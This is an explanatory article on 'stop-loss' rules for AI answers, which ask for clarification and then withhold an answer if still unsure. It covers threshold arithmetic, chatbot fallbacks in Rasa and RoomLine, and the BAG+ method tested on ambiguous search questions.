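# Stop-loss rules for AI answers: withholding a response that clarification has not settled

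## What a stop-loss rule for answers is

A stop-loss rule for answers is a policy under which an AI system asks the user for clarification when it is unsure, and withholds its answer if it is still unsure after the user replies. The policy reflects a preference for giving no answer over giving a clear one without good grounds.

A stop-loss rule aims to prevent false clarity, which is a definite, unqualified answer that the system's own evidence does not support. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes tools that may make things up less often than before but still state their errors in polished, confident language, while growing trust makes users less likely to catch them. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), a study of accuracy in long conversations, treats confident error as the most harmful kind for much the same reason, since a user who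 sees no sign of doubt has no cue to correct anything.

The name "stop-loss" comes from trading, where an investor sells a position once its loss reaches a preset limit. AI researchers call withholding an answer "abstention". *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines it as the refusal to answer a query.

*When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (Kaminski and Lo, 2014) examines when a stop-loss rule in trading raises returns. The rule moves a whole portfolio into a safe asset once its cumulative return drops below a limit, and moves it back after a good enough period. Returns with and without the rule differ only while the money is in the safe asset, so the rule's effect depends on what the portfolio would have earned during that time. If returns follow a random walk, past losses don't help predict future ones, and the rule always lowers the expected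 return because it sometimes swaps a higher-yielding asset for a lower-yielding one. The rule can raise the return if losses tend to persist, or if markets alternate between good and bad spells and it is triggered mostly in the bad ones. Similarly, a stop-loss rule for answers needs low confidence to go together with wrong answers, or it withholds answers at random. The timing differs, because a trader sells after losing money, whereas a system that withholds an answer has so far only tested the user's patience.

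### The loop

Step by step, the rule works like this:

1. The system drafts an answer and estimates its confidence, the probability that the draft is right. (It can do so by generating a number in words, for instance, or by sampling several answers and counting how many agree.)
2. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the system gives the answer.
3. If not, it asks the user a question and receives a reply. This exchange is a clarifying turn.
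4. It adds the reply to what it has and estimates its confidence again.
5. It answers if the new confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it asks again, if another question is worth the trouble, or withholds the answer.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, built something very close to a stop-loss rule for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. His gate chooses whether to execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The robot can ask only one question, and after the person replies, the gate must choose between executing and refusing. The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) can ask questions over many rounds, but it has no option to refuse. Once further questions are no longer worth asking, it commits to its best guess. A stop-loss rule also lets the system give no answer at that point.

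The survey by Wen and colleagues reverses the steps, so that abstention prompts a request for more information. Apart from the initial refusal, a system that declines, asks, and then answers goes through the same loop, so the difference is small.

### Ways of withholding

Silence is the simplest form of abstention, but it usually works poorly because the user can't tell a withheld answer from a crash. Saying "I don't know" removes that confusion. Giving a reason, such as "I can't tell which of your two prescriptions you mean", is more useful still because it shows the user what to clarify. A handoff passes the question to a person or another service. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) study handoffs between AI systems, in which a small model chooses, before attempting an answer, whether to solve a problem itself or delegate it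 to a stronger system.

Researchers define abstention differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Wen and colleagues count five kinds of expression, including refuting the question, offering several perspectives without a preference, and answering cautiously with a disclaimer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline when they should, counts a request for clarification as appropriate abstention when the question is underspecified. Under the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's limits also counts. Under a stop-loss rule, a clarifying question is an attempt to avoid abstaining, and an approximate answer with a disclaimer is a hedged answer, which is an alternative to withholding. A model could therefore score well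 on abstention in these tests without ever withholding an answer.

### Doubt about the question and doubt about the facts

A system may have low confidence in an answer because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the information. "When did the museum open?" may be about this morning's hours or the year of its founding, and the user can clarify which in two words. "How many people visited the museum in 1911?" is clear, but if the system lacks the figure, the user probably does too. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) credits Zhang and Choi (2023) with one of the first attempts to distinguish these two sources of low confidence.

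An experiment can separate ambiguity from missing knowledge by using pairs of questions that differ in almost nothing else. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates ambiguity by pairing a question that has exactly one correct answer with a near-copy that lacks the identifying detail and so has several well-known answers. It isolates missing knowledge by pairing a question about a real person, place or product with the same question about an invented one. If a model behaves differently on the two questions in a pair, the wording and topic can't easily explain the difference.

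The distinction determines what step 3 of the loop can achieve. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) compared models' ordinary answers with their answers when they had the intended reading of an ambiguous question. The intended reading helped Gemini-2.5-Flash a lot, but it helped Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rather little, because Qwen3-8B often lacked the facts under any reading. When a system lacks the facts, a clarifying question wastes the user's time, and the system should withhold its answer or look up the facts instead. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, though. When a patient replies that the pain started on Tuesday, the reply makes the question clearer and also supplies a fact that only the patient had.

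*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer them. Instead, they give a single best guess based on an unstated assumption about what the user meant, which creates false clarity that one question could have prevented.

Refusing a harmful request is different from applying a stop-loss rule, although the two often look the same to the user. A system may have an excellent answer to a question about making a poison, and more confidence in that answer would make it worse to give. Wen and colleagues score whether the query has an answer, how confident the model is, and whether the query and answer agree with human values, and a zero on any of these means full abstention. That scheme makes sense for a whole chatbot, but a stop-loss rule concerns only the parts that better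 information could change.

Derner distinguishes the cases by assigning each its own penalties. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous in a work cell that stocks three types of bolt, so the robot should ask which type is meant. An instruction that needs a tool the robot lacks is infeasible, and one that breaks a safety rule is unsafe. The robot should refuse both, but the penalty for acting on the infeasible instruction is 3 units, while the penalty for acting on the unsafe one is 20.

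### Where the threshold comes from

Costs of this kind also fix the threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and abstaining is worth 0. If the system's confidence is p, answering is worth on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(1+L). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the system should answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. With L = 4 the threshold is 0.8, and with L = 19 it is 0.95. With L = 0 the threshold is 0, so the system should always guess.

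The idea is at least as old as Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and showed how the system's error rate depends on its rejection rate. Engineers call the choice to reject an input the reject option. Its modern form owes much to El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), which describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces a label and one that determines whether to output it. The broader field that studies such predictors is called selective prediction.

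The trading result turns out to contain the same formula. In a market that switches between good and bad spells, Kaminski and Lo show that a stop-loss rule breaks even or better if the share of its stops that fall in bad spells is at least

(return in good spells − safe return) / (return in good spells − return in bad spells).

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −L and an abstention 0, withholding a batch of answers raises the total score when more than 1/(1+L) of them would have been wrong. This share equals one minus the confidence threshold, so with L = 4 it is one in five. This is a useful check on a system already in service, because it requires only counting how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong and doesn't rely on the confidence scores.

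Abstaining can be worth more or less than 0. If a handoff usually gets the user a good answer after some delay, abstaining might be worth 0.5, and the threshold becomes (L + 0.5)/(1 + L), or 0.9 when L is 4. If the user has nobody else to turn to and abstaining is worth −0.5, the threshold for the same L is 0.7. A system with a good helpdesk behind it should therefore require more confidence before answering than the same system on its own.

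The formula assumes the confidence is accurate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities it uses contain errors. Somebody also has to choose L. If nobody can quantify the harm of a mistake, the system can instead answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among its answers within a chosen limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents this formulation alongside the cost-based one.

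### When to stop asking

The same arithmetic determines how long the system should keep asking questions. In an example with L = 4, the threshold is 0.8. Each question subtracts 0.1 from the payoff for the user's time and annoyance, and the system starts with a confidence of 0.65. Answering now has an expected payoff of 0.65 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.75, so if the system had to stop here, it would withhold the answer and get 0.

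Suppose a clarifying question has a 60% chance of raising the confidence to 0.95. At that confidence, an answer is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75. In the other 40% of cases, the system still withholds and gets 0. After deducting 0.1 for asking, the question is worth 0.6 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.35, compared with 0 for withholding at once.

Now suppose the reply didn't help, and the best remaining question has only a 10% chance of reaching 0.95. Asking it has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.1 = −0.025, so the system stops and withholds the answer. The 0.1 already deducted doesn't affect this decision, because it is lost whether or not the system asks again.

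For these numbers to be consistent, an unhelpful reply must lower the confidence to 0.2, because 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 equals the original 0.65. A confidence score that rises after every reply, whatever the reply contains, can't be a valid probability, and a loop that relies on it will end in an answer nearly every time.

Decision theorists call this kind of calculation the value of information, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a reply can't have positive value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permitted actions or the value of its options. Even a reply that reduces doubt may not justify the question. If L rises to 19 in the example, an answer at 0.95 is worth exactly zero, so the question that was worth 0.35 is now worth −0.1, even though the reply would be just as informative.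 Higher stakes can therefore lead to fewer questions and more withheld answers.

The five-step loop is therefore a simplification, because it asks only when confidence is below the threshold, and a question can be worth asking above it too. At 0.85, with L back at 4, answering at once is worth 0.25. A question certain to reveal whether the draft was right would be worth 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accordingly has the agent ask whenever asking is worth more than acting now. The same effect appears in Derner's thresholds. When the only alternative to a clear instruction is an unsafe one, his robot executes without asking only if the probability of "clear" exceeds 18/19, about 0.95. Once the robot has used its question and must either execute or refuse, the threshold falls to 5/6, about 0.83, under the same penalties.

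Many systems skip the calculation and allow a fixed number of questions, which only approximates it. In the example, a limit of one question happens to be right. Requiring a second question would lose 0.025 each time the first one failed. If the second question had a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, it would be worth 0.2 × 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.05, and a limit of one would lose that gain.

Dong and colleagues measured how much worse such shortcuts perform than calculating whether a question is worth asking. In their method, a language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the replies to several candidate questions, and asks the best one only if its expected gain exceeds the penalty for asking. They compared this with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until confidence passes a threshold. One task was a guessing game that mixed animals (worth 1 point)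 with medical diagnoses (worth 10). With a penalty of 0.01 per question, their method earned 14.14 points, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they found by tuning. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

Those are good results, though they come from GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. But the method depends on the model forecasting how replies will change its own confidence, which a fixed limit doesn't require. Even Dong and colleagues' algorithm caps the number of questions as a backstop.

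### Judging a rule on ten answers

Suppose a system drafts ten answers. Six are right, with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.55, and four are wrong, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the last column, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −4.

| Threshold | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Coverage | Risk | Total value at L = 4 |
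|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 4 | 100% | 40% | −10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 80% | 25% | −2 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 40% | 25% | −1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 1 |

A threshold of 0.7 cuts the risk from 40% to 17%, but it also withholds one right answer, the one scored 0.55. Withholding an answer that would have been right is called over-abstention, and a threshold nearly always causes some. Risk alone is a poor measure because it doesn't count these withheld answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a system can trivially reach zero risk by rejecting everything.

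Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 makes the results worse. It withholds two right answers and still lets through the wrong one at 0.9. That answer is an example of false clarity, and no threshold can withhold it without also withholding almost everything else. The formula recommended 0.8 for L = 4, but 0.7 does better in this batch because the answers at 0.7 and 0.75 both happened to be right. Over thousands of answers with accurate confidences, 0.8 would give better results.

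Accurate here means calibrated: among answers with a confidence of about 0.8, about 80% should be right. The six answers at or above 0.7 have an average confidence of 0.83, and five of the six are right, which is also 0.83. The four below average 0.46, and only one is right, so the system is overconfident at the lower end. (Ten answers are far too few to judge this in earnest.)

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. There are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer here. The right answer scores higher in 18 and ties in one, so the AUROC is 18.5/24, or 0.77. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.0.

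A score can have either property without the other. Halving all ten confidences leaves the AUROC at 0.77 but ruins the calibration, and a threshold of 0.7 then withholds everything. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 makes the calibration perfect, since six in ten are right, but lowers the AUROC to 0.5. A threshold can then only release all ten answers or none, because the score, like the trigger in the random walk, carries no information about which answers are right.

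Yang and colleagues found a version of this problem when they trained a copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a stronger model's explanations of when to solve a maths problem and when to delegate it. The copy chose to solve 82.4% of the problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Another copy, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct choice, chose correctly 87.8% of the time.

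## Chatbots that ask again and then hand over to a person

Customer-service systems used stop-loss rules years before language models could hold a conversation. One well-documented example is the Two-Stage Fallback in Rasa, an open-source toolkit for building chatbots. For such a chatbot, developers list intents, or things a user might want, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. They attach a reply or a procedure to each, so the chatbot doesn't compose its own answers. A classifier scores each incoming message against the list, and the chatbot acts on the highest-scoring intent. If that score is too low, the fallback starts instead.

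### One message through the rule

Suppose a bank's chatbot has a confidence threshold of 0.7, as in the sample configuration in Rasa's *Fallback and Human Handoff*. A customer types "my card's gone funny", and the classifier's best guess is a lost card, with a confidence of 0.46. That is below the threshold, so the chatbot asks whether the customer wants to report a lost card.

If the customer says yes, the conversation continues as if the classifier had been confident. If the customer says no, the chatbot apologises and asks for a rephrasing, and the customer tries "the machine won't take it". If an intent now scores 0.7 or more, the chatbot acts on it without checking. If the best guess still scores below 0.7, such as 0.52 for a request to find a cash machine, the chatbot asks the customer to confirm it. A yes lets the conversation continue, and a second no triggers the final fallback,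 which can be an apology or a handoff to a person.

The customer may therefore go through three clarifying turns: a confirmation, a rephrasing and another confirmation. When Rasa introduced the rule, it limited the chatbot to one request to rephrase, to avoid "mindless repetitions".

Unlike the five-step loop, this rule ends with the customer's yes or no instead of a new score compared with the threshold. This is sensible because customers' answers are a better guide to what they want than a classifier's prediction, as long as they understand the question. The first version showed customers the developers' internal label for the intent by default, and Rasa advised developers to replace it with something a customer might say.

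The procedure is weakest after the customer rephrases, because a high score then triggers an answer without confirmation. If the classifier had scored the cash machine at 0.75 instead of 0.52, the customer with the faulty card would have received directions to a cash machine with no chance to object first.

### Choosing the thresholds

Developers can adjust three thresholds. The first is the minimum score for the best intent. Rasa's default configuration sets it at 0.3, far below the 0.7 in the sample. At 0.3, the chatbot would have started reporting the customer's card as lost without asking anything.

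The second threshold, which Rasa calls the ambiguity threshold, is the minimum gap between the scores of the two best intents. The same default configuration sets it at 0.1. It would have stopped the chatbot if another intent, such as a damaged card, had scored above 0.36. If the scores add up to 1, this threshold matters only when the best score is below 0.55, because with a higher best score the gap is always more than 0.1. It therefore has no effect when the first threshold is 0.7.

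The third threshold applies to the chatbot's next action, which a separate model chooses. That model's confidence can be low even when the user's intent is clear. If it falls below the threshold, 0.4 by default, the chatbot says it didn't understand and asks the user to rephrase, without going through the two stages.

Rasa advises developers to choose the first threshold by running the classifier on messages it hasn't seen in training and plotting the scores of its right and wrong guesses. The two groups overlap. In Rasa's example, 0.45 is a reasonable compromise, but developers who care more about correct classification than about bothering users can set the threshold at 0.75 or even 0.9. In *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a thread on Rasa's user forum, Charles wrote that 0.7 was too high for some intents, which scored around 0.6. The person who replied called the matter "still an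 open research question".

### Thresholds from measured costs

Spoken dialogue researchers had already tried to choose between asking and acting by calculating the likely consequences of each. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, credits Paek and Horvitz (2000) with a voice system that continually updated its estimate of what the user wanted. The system offered help with a calendar and chose whichever response had the highest expected utility, including asking again or apologising and dropping the offer. In one trial, it picked up a muffled "yes". Acceptance was the most likely meaning, but the system still asked the user to repeat it, because acting on a mistake would have been worse than asking. The user then gave a clear "sure", which confirmed the acceptance.

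Paek and Horvitz estimated the probabilities by hand. *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) instead measured the damage done by errors in RoomLine, a telephone system for reserving conference rooms, by comparing the errors in each conversation with whether the user got the right reservation. Misunderstanding a user did 2.24 times as much damage as failing to understand. At that ratio, the system should act on a doubtful interpretation if the chance of being wrong is below 1/2.24, or about 0.45, so the confidence threshold should be about 0.55.

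However, a single threshold ignores differences between questions. Bohus and Rudnicky's *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (2005) proposes a separate threshold for each stage of a conversation, and Bohus's thesis gives the full method. He divided RoomLine's questions into three kinds and counted how many details the system took down correctly and incorrectly per turn. He then used a regression on 449 conversations to estimate how much each kind of detail raised or lowered the log odds of a successful reservation. He simulated different thresholds on the recorded conversations and picked the one with the best total effect.

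| Kind of question | Value of a correct detail | Cost of an incorrect detail | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Specific, such as a start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

A wrong start time can ruin a reservation, so RoomLine should reject a caller's answer about the time unless the confidence score is fairly high. Mistakes at the opening question do less harm, and the confidence scores there were also misleading. Bohus had trained the scoring model on earlier callers, many of whom were testing the system's limits with long requests it couldn't handle, so the model gave long sentences low scores. With the fixed threshold of 0.3 that it used during the study, RoomLine wrongly rejected 17.4% of replies to open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere.

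The result for specific questions is the most reliable. The estimates of harm from errors in the other two rows are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for yes-or-no questions any threshold up to about 0.6 performs nearly as well as 0. Still, the table is a good argument against using one threshold for all questions. Dialogflow CX, a chatbot builder from Google Cloud, has a default threshold of 0.3 and also uses 0.3 when the setting is 0, so entering 0 doesn't make it accept everything.

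### How many questions to ask

*Design graceful fallbacks and handoffs*, part of Microsoft's guidance for its AI agent builder Copilot Studio, recommends asking no more than two fallback questions in a session before directing the user elsewhere. Microsoft counts both "Did you mean...?" and "Can you say it another way?" as fallbacks, so Rasa's rule can exceed this limit by one. In NICE's *Set Up NLU and Action Fallback*, the contact-centre software gives its fallback message after the customer rejects one guess.

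Microsoft cites no study for the number two. It suggests that designers consider how many times they would be willing to repeat themselves before getting frustrated. The convention is older than Copilot Studio. Bohus and Rudnicky describe telephone systems that repeat the question after the first failure, offer more help after the second and transfer the caller to an operator after the third. They call such rules simple and uninformed.

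Their own data give some support for a low limit. In one group of RoomLine conversations, the system chose at random among ten ways to recover when it failed to understand. After a request to rephrase, it understood the next reply 48.6% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance, two requests would succeed in 74% of cases and three in 86%, so the third would help about 13 callers in 100. The real gain is probably smaller, because one error made another more likely on the next turn. But whether a third request is worth making depends on the value of the caller's time, as in the stopping calculation, and the study didn't measure that value.

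Recovery depended a good deal on how the system responded. Saying nothing led to an understood reply only 31.2% of the time, compared with 58.5% for a full help message with sample answers. Dropping the question and trying another approach worked best, at 64.4%. For example, if RoomLine couldn't determine whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it started suggesting rooms one by one.

In a second group, Bohus listened to the callers and picked the recovery method himself. Among non-native speakers of English, the share of successful reservations rose from 31.6% to 57.4%, though native speakers showed no gain. Bohus could understand speech that the software often failed to recognize, so the result shows that better choices exist, but not that a program could make them. Still, it suggests that improving the second question might help more than deciding whether to allow a third.

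### What happens at the handoff

By default, Rasa's final fallback sends an apology and resets the conversation to its state before the unclear message, because the failed turns could interfere with the chatbot's later choice of actions. But the reset also discards the two guesses that the customer rejected. If the customer tries a third wording, the rule starts again, and the chatbot can ask about the lost card again. Rasa's limit therefore applies to only one attempt, not to the whole session as Microsoft's does.

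A person taking over would want to see those failed turns. Rasa's sample code for a handoff passes the conversation record to customer service, stops the chatbot from replying and then resets its state. The developer has to add this code because the default action doesn't contact anyone. Microsoft also recommends that a handoff should preserve the user's progress, because users who have to start again may give up. Neither company's guidance includes figures for how many customers reach a person or abandon the conversation.

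A chatbot can also offer a reduced service when it is unsure of the user's goal. *Scope services when in doubt*, one of Microsoft's design guidelines for AI systems, recommends either this or asking for clarification. If an assistant can't tell whether to call Bill G. or Bill C., asking can be less trouble than calling the wrong one. It could instead show both numbers and let the user dial.

### Why a fixed list makes the rule easier

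When a chatbot works from a fixed list of intents, most of the doubt is about what the customer wants, and the customer can settle that. Once the chatbot has identified a request for a balance, it looks the balance up. With an open factual question, there is often doubt about the facts as well.

Confidence is also easier to estimate for the classifier because it compares a few dozen known options. A language model that clarifies or abstains on open questions has no list of possible answers, and it must account for the same answer taking many forms.

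The drawback is that some requests aren't on the list. Bohus and Rudnicky attribute about 30% of RoomLine's failures to understand to requests for features it didn't have, attempts to correct it, and phrases outside its grammar. Rephrasing would not have helped a caller who asked whether a room had windows, because RoomLine had no such information.

Low scores don't reliably identify requests outside the chatbot's scope. Jakub, in *Rasa classifies random input as intents with high probability*, reported that some irrelevant messages scored above 0.9, so raising the threshold wouldn't help. Another user in the same forum thread found that the classifier assigned an intent even to "123456". Rasa recommends adding an intent for out-of-scope requests, with examples such as ordering food, so that the chatbot can decline them at once. This works best for requests that developers have anticipated.

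### Handoff in current products

Rasa now labels its documentation for the Two-Stage Fallback as legacy and refers people who come for its open-source code to a newer system called CALM. In CALM, a language model interprets what the user says, and logic that developers write in advance handles the business procedures. According to Rasa's *Put Next-Gen AI Assistants in Production Today with CALM*, developers no longer have to start by collecting example messages for each intent. Customers may still have the old classifier, so the upgrade instructions for version 3.17 in Rasa's *migration guide* tell them to search their configurations for it and offer a workaround to those who can't yet replace it.

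Rasa supplies CALM with ready-made procedures for clarification, for requests the assistant can't handle and for human handoff. In Rasa's *Handling deviations from the happy path*, the assistant hands over to a person when the user asks for one or when it can't handle the request. This covers the caller who asked about windows better than a rule that waits for two rejected guesses. But the system has to detect when it can't handle a request, and developers can't adjust this condition as simply as they could move a threshold from 0.7 to 0.6.

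Developers can also write the handoff into a language model's instructions. In an example from Salesforce, the agent must give the customer the seller's name and actual email address, and tell them to contact the seller directly. Salesforce treats it as a sign that a conversation has broken down when users keep rephrasing, or when the agent keeps apologizing and asking clarifying questions. It notes that a handoff to a person isn't always possible, and suggests logging these conversations, with the user's consent, to help developers improve the agent.

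## A language model that can clarify, abstain or answer

A language model has no fixed list of intents to score, but it can answer the same question several times. Because it picks words partly at random, the answers may differ. Ten matching answers suggest that the model has some basis for its claim, while six different ones suggest that it is guessing. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* describes Belief-Augmented Generation (BAG), which shows a model ten of its own answers and has it choose whether to ask the user a question, abstain or answer.

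### From ten samples to a decision

One of the test questions is "Who was the female singer on Gimme Shelter?" It has two good answers, because Merry Clayton sang on the recording and Lisa Fischer sang it on tour. BAG would handle it like this, with made-up counts:

1. The model answers the question ten times, each time without seeing its other attempts. Five answers name Clayton, three name Fischer, and two name a singer who had nothing to do with the song.
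2. A new prompt shows the model the question and all ten answers. It tells the model to answer if they agree, to ask if they reflect different readings of the question, and to abstain if they contradict each other and no question to the user would help.
3. The model notices that Clayton and Fischer belong to different readings, and asks whether the user means the recording or the tour.
4. The user says "the recording", and the model answers.

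The extended version, BAG+, adds a check before the last answer, which makes it a stop-loss rule with a limit of one clarifying turn. The model samples ten new answers to the whole conversation, and this time it may only answer or abstain. Its instructions are to answer if more than 70% of the samples, so at least eight of the ten, make the same claim. For example, if nine now name Clayton, the user gets her name, but if only six do, the user gets a polite refusal.

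In one run, a user asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, who plays the queen on *Game of Thrones*. The samples disagreed, and the model asked whether the user meant Daenerys Targaryen or Cersei Lannister. The user replied "Margaery Tyrell". Nine of the ten new samples named Natalie Dormer, one named a "Natalie Dreyfuss", and the model correctly answered Dormer. Rasa's chatbot would have needed another turn here.

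The 70% threshold is only a sentence in the prompt. The model counts its own samples, and no other program checks the count.

### Semantic entropy

BAG produces a decision but no number for how much the samples disagree. Semantic entropy, which *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* credits to Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), supplies one. It first groups the answers by meaning, so "Merry Clayton" and "The singer was Merry Clayton" count as the same answer. If p is the share of the samples in each group, the entropy is

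H = −Σ p ln p.

If ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2, their entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all differ.

Entropy measures how much the answers differ but not why. Five samples for Clayton and five for Fischer give an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so do five samples for each of two invented dates. The user could settle only the first disagreement, so a system could use entropy alone to decide when to withhold an answer, but not whether to ask for clarification. BAG has the model read the samples because their wording may show which kind of disagreement it is.

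The researchers used entropy afterwards to test whether the models' choices fitted their samples. Qwen3-14B and Gemini-2.5-Flash mostly answered directly when entropy was low, and asked or abstained more often as it rose. When the models had the same three options but saw no samples, their choices didn't follow entropy. Asking a model whether it is sure therefore seems to be a poor substitute for checking whether its samples agree.

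Low entropy doesn't guarantee a right answer, though. A model that has only learned about the recording will name Clayton ten times. A user who meant the tour then gets a wrong answer with no warning, and no agreement threshold can prevent this.

### The test on search questions

The questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset of real Google searches. Annotators looked through Wikipedia for every possible answer to each question and wrote a clearer version of the question for each answer. The researchers dropped 170 questions because annotators disagreed about whether they were ambiguous, and kept 1,832. More than half of these are ambiguous, with about three readings each.

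They tested six models, which had to answer from memory. For each question, one reading was treated as the intended one, and Gemini-2.5-Flash played a user who meant it. A conversation had at most four turns: the question, a clarifying question, the user's reply and the final response.

The simulated user was less helpful than most people would be. In one conversation it asked for the breed of the dog in *Midsomer Murders*, and the model asked which of the show's two detectives it meant. The simulated user replied "I don't know", as it was instructed to do when a question wouldn't help, whereas a person would probably have mentioned the breed. The test may therefore understate how much clarifying questions can help.

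Without BAG, the models asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions, but their other responses didn't always hide the ambiguity. The researchers read two models' responses to 33 ambiguous questions and found that about half stated the assumed reading, for example by starting with "In the US". About a quarter listed several answers. The plainest cases of false clarity, between 15% and 20% of responses, gave one answer with no sign that the question had another reading.

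The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The third column is for models given the annotators' clear version of the question, and the fourth is for BAG+ with each model's best prompt. The last column shows how far semantic entropy fell after a clarifying turn.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Given the intended reading | BAG+, best prompt | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9 | 36.3 | 44.7 | 14% |
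| OLMo2-13B | 45.3 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 20% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7 | 25.2 | 52.9 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 33.7 | 60.2 | 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 63.8 | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 54% |

The average gain over ordinary answers is 18.5 points. This is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried three prompts and picked the best one for each model using the same questions they measured the gain on. Qwen3-8B reached 60.2% with one prompt but 40.8% with another. Across all three prompts, the average gain is about 14 points.

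OLMo3-7B gained the most, although clarification hardly changed its samples and even giving it the intended reading raised its accuracy by only half a point. It mostly lacked the facts needed to answer, so most of its gain must have come from withholding answers. By contrast, clarification cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's entropy by more than half.

Comparing BAG+ with plain BAG shows the effect of the final check. With each model's best prompt, plain BAG gained 12.4 points on average, about 6 fewer than BAG+. With one of the prompts, the check raised OLMo3-7B from 26.7% to 52.9%. That prompt led to many clarifying questions, and without the check OLMo3-7B had to answer after each reply, whether or not it could answer correctly.

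### How many answers were left?

The accuracy figures for BAG+ leave out every question on which the model abstained, so the gain means little without coverage.

Qwen3-8B got 33 questions in 100 right without BAG. With BAG+, an accuracy of 60.2% would mean 54 right answers if it answered 90 of the 100, a big improvement, but only 24 if it answered 40, fewer than before. The break-even coverage is 55%. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* charts how often models chose each strategy, but no table in the paper or its appendices gives coverage alongside accuracy. A fair comparison would also hold coverage equal by letting the ordinary model withhold its least certain answers.

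The published figures do allow a rough lower limit. The researchers sorted the questions by what each model chose to do in its first response, and checked how often its ordinary answer would have been right:

| Model | Answered directly | Asked the user | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 45.8% | 28.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.2% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.3% | 33.5% | 19.5% |

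Qwen3-8B must have answered roughly 45% to 50% of the questions directly for its three figures to average out at its overall accuracy of 33.1%. This range is approximate because each figure is an average over three prompts. Coverage also includes any clarifying turns that ended in an answer, so it could have been above or below the 55% break-even.

Qwen3-8B's abstentions look well chosen. More than 91% of the answers it withheld at this stage would have been wrong, so withholding them is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does less than a tenth as much harm as a right one does good. OLMo2-7B did much worse, with abstentions that were little better than random. Of the answers it withheld, 31.5% would have been right, compared with 33.9% of all its answers.

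Whether the remaining answers are accurate enough depends on how much harm a wrong one does. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0, Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy of 69.8% gives an average of −0.51 per answer, so abstaining would be better. A stricter threshold than 70% agreement might fix this, but the researchers tried only one.

BAG+ also takes a lot of computation. In a conversation with a clarifying turn, the model generates 22 responses: ten samples and a decision before the user's reply, and the same again after it. Asking for one-sentence samples cuts their length by up to a factor of ten and barely affects ordinary accuracy. But it lowered Qwen3-8B's result with its best prompt from 60.2% to 46.1%, probably because short answers often omit the details that show how the model read the question.

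### Ambiguity that the model invents

BAG relies on those details to tell ambiguity from ignorance. If some samples mention the FIFA World Cup and others the Rugby World Cup, the model can detect two interpretations of the question, and it usually asks a useful clarifying question.

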